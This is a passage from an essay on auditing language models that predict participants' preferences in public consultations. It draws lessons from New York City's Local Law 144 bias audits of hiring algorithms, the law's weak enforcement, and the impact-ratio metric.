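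The objection is weaker where the alternative is no participation at all. Most people will never have time to judge thousands of proposals, and elected politicians often represent their voters badly, as Lazar and Manuali acknowledge. They also think equality and public control matter much less for a chatbot's conversational manners than for the state's coercive power, and they see little harm in using language models to help design chatbots. That concession may not cover every rule for AI systems. A rule about whether a chatbot should report a user to the police, for instance, is much closer to an exercise of state power than a rule about emojis.

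### Predictions that inform a vote

Organisers can reply that predictions may inform a decision without replacing a vote. A model could identify likely objections and groups that nobody has consulted, or suggest which of 3,000 comments to discuss first. People would then debate and decide for themselves. Lazar and Manuali accept a similar role for some of these tools, which they think could help people discover what their fellow citizens believe, as long as the tools are used only in informal public discussion and not to settle disputes. They note that one project on Remesh, which used predicted preferences along the way, planned to finish with a public vote on each policy.

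The reply works only if the final vote offers a real choice. In the first round of the Habermas Machine, for example, people vote on only four of the 64 statements, and predictions determine which four.

An organiser could reduce this problem by publishing the eliminated statements and letting participants restore any that get enough signatures. If people then preferred several restored statements to a finalist, that would show the predictions had partly determined the decision rather than only informing it.

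An organization can also say "the model only informs us" to avoid a rule that applies only to models that decide. New York's experience with hiring algorithms suggests that this is a serious weakness in such rules.

### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 covers automated tools that score, classify or recommend job candidates. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. Those who don't comply face civil penalties.

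The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement about the tool. They exclude anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing it, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the employer can choose and pay the auditor.

The rules also specify which data an audit can use. An auditor normally uses records of how the tool has treated real candidates, and can pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data but must explain why and describe where the data came from.

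The main calculation is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The rest did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of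 a tool meets this test, and outsiders can't see how they decided. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, even though the rules included a definition.

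In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city department responsible for enforcement had found one. The department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Candidates were unlikely to complain, since they often didn't know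 that an algorithm had screened them.

### Which lessons carry over

People in a consultation are in much the same position as those job candidates, because they can't complain about predicted votes they have never heard of. An audit requirement should therefore apply whenever an organiser uses predictions to select, rank or summarise proposals, whether or not the organiser believes the predictions influenced the outcome. The organiser should also have to declare every such use in a public list, so that anyone could see when an audit was missing. In New York, by contrast, a missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law, used an exempt tool or used no tool at all.

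New York's rules on ownership and involvement would transfer easily. So would its preference for data from actual use, which would stop a developer from testing its model only on presidential approval. The exception that allows test data would need to be narrower, because almost every new consultation starts with too few records.

The impact ratio doesn't work for models that predict stakeholder preferences. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another support a proposal. A model that predicted those figures exactly would get a ratio of 0.5, which would look like bias, while a model that wrongly predicted 60% for both groups would get the ideal ratio of 1. Groups in a consultation are entitled to disagree, so an auditor should instead compare the size and direction of the model's errors in each group.

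A hiring auditor can calculate selection rates from the tool's own records, without finding out whether the rejected candidates would have been good at the job. An auditor of a preference-predicting model also needs human answers for the votes it predicted, which someone has to collect because the model's records don't contain them. This makes the audit more expensive, but also more informative about whether the model is right.

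Two other features would do harm if a consultation copied them. New York lets auditors leave out of the calculation any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a consultation of 1,000 people, that could exclude 19 people who use a chatbot to communicate because of a disability and who may have the most at stake in the chatbot's rules. The law's annual audit suits a tool that does the same job all year, but a preference-predicting model may get new questions every month.

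### Laws that could create more auditors

Two state measures from 2026 could increase the number of professional AI auditors. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. California AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors.

Neither appears to cover a consultation just because it uses a model to predict preferences. A firm that rents a language model and writes prompts for it is not a large frontier developer. The audit of the company that supplies the model would be separate, and nothing suggests that it would compare predicted votes with real ones. A register could help an organiser find an auditor, but it wouldn't require the organiser to hire one. Being listed wouldn't guarantee that an auditor had the right skills either, since someone who is good at testing a model for dangerous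 capabilities may never have drawn a random sample of participants.
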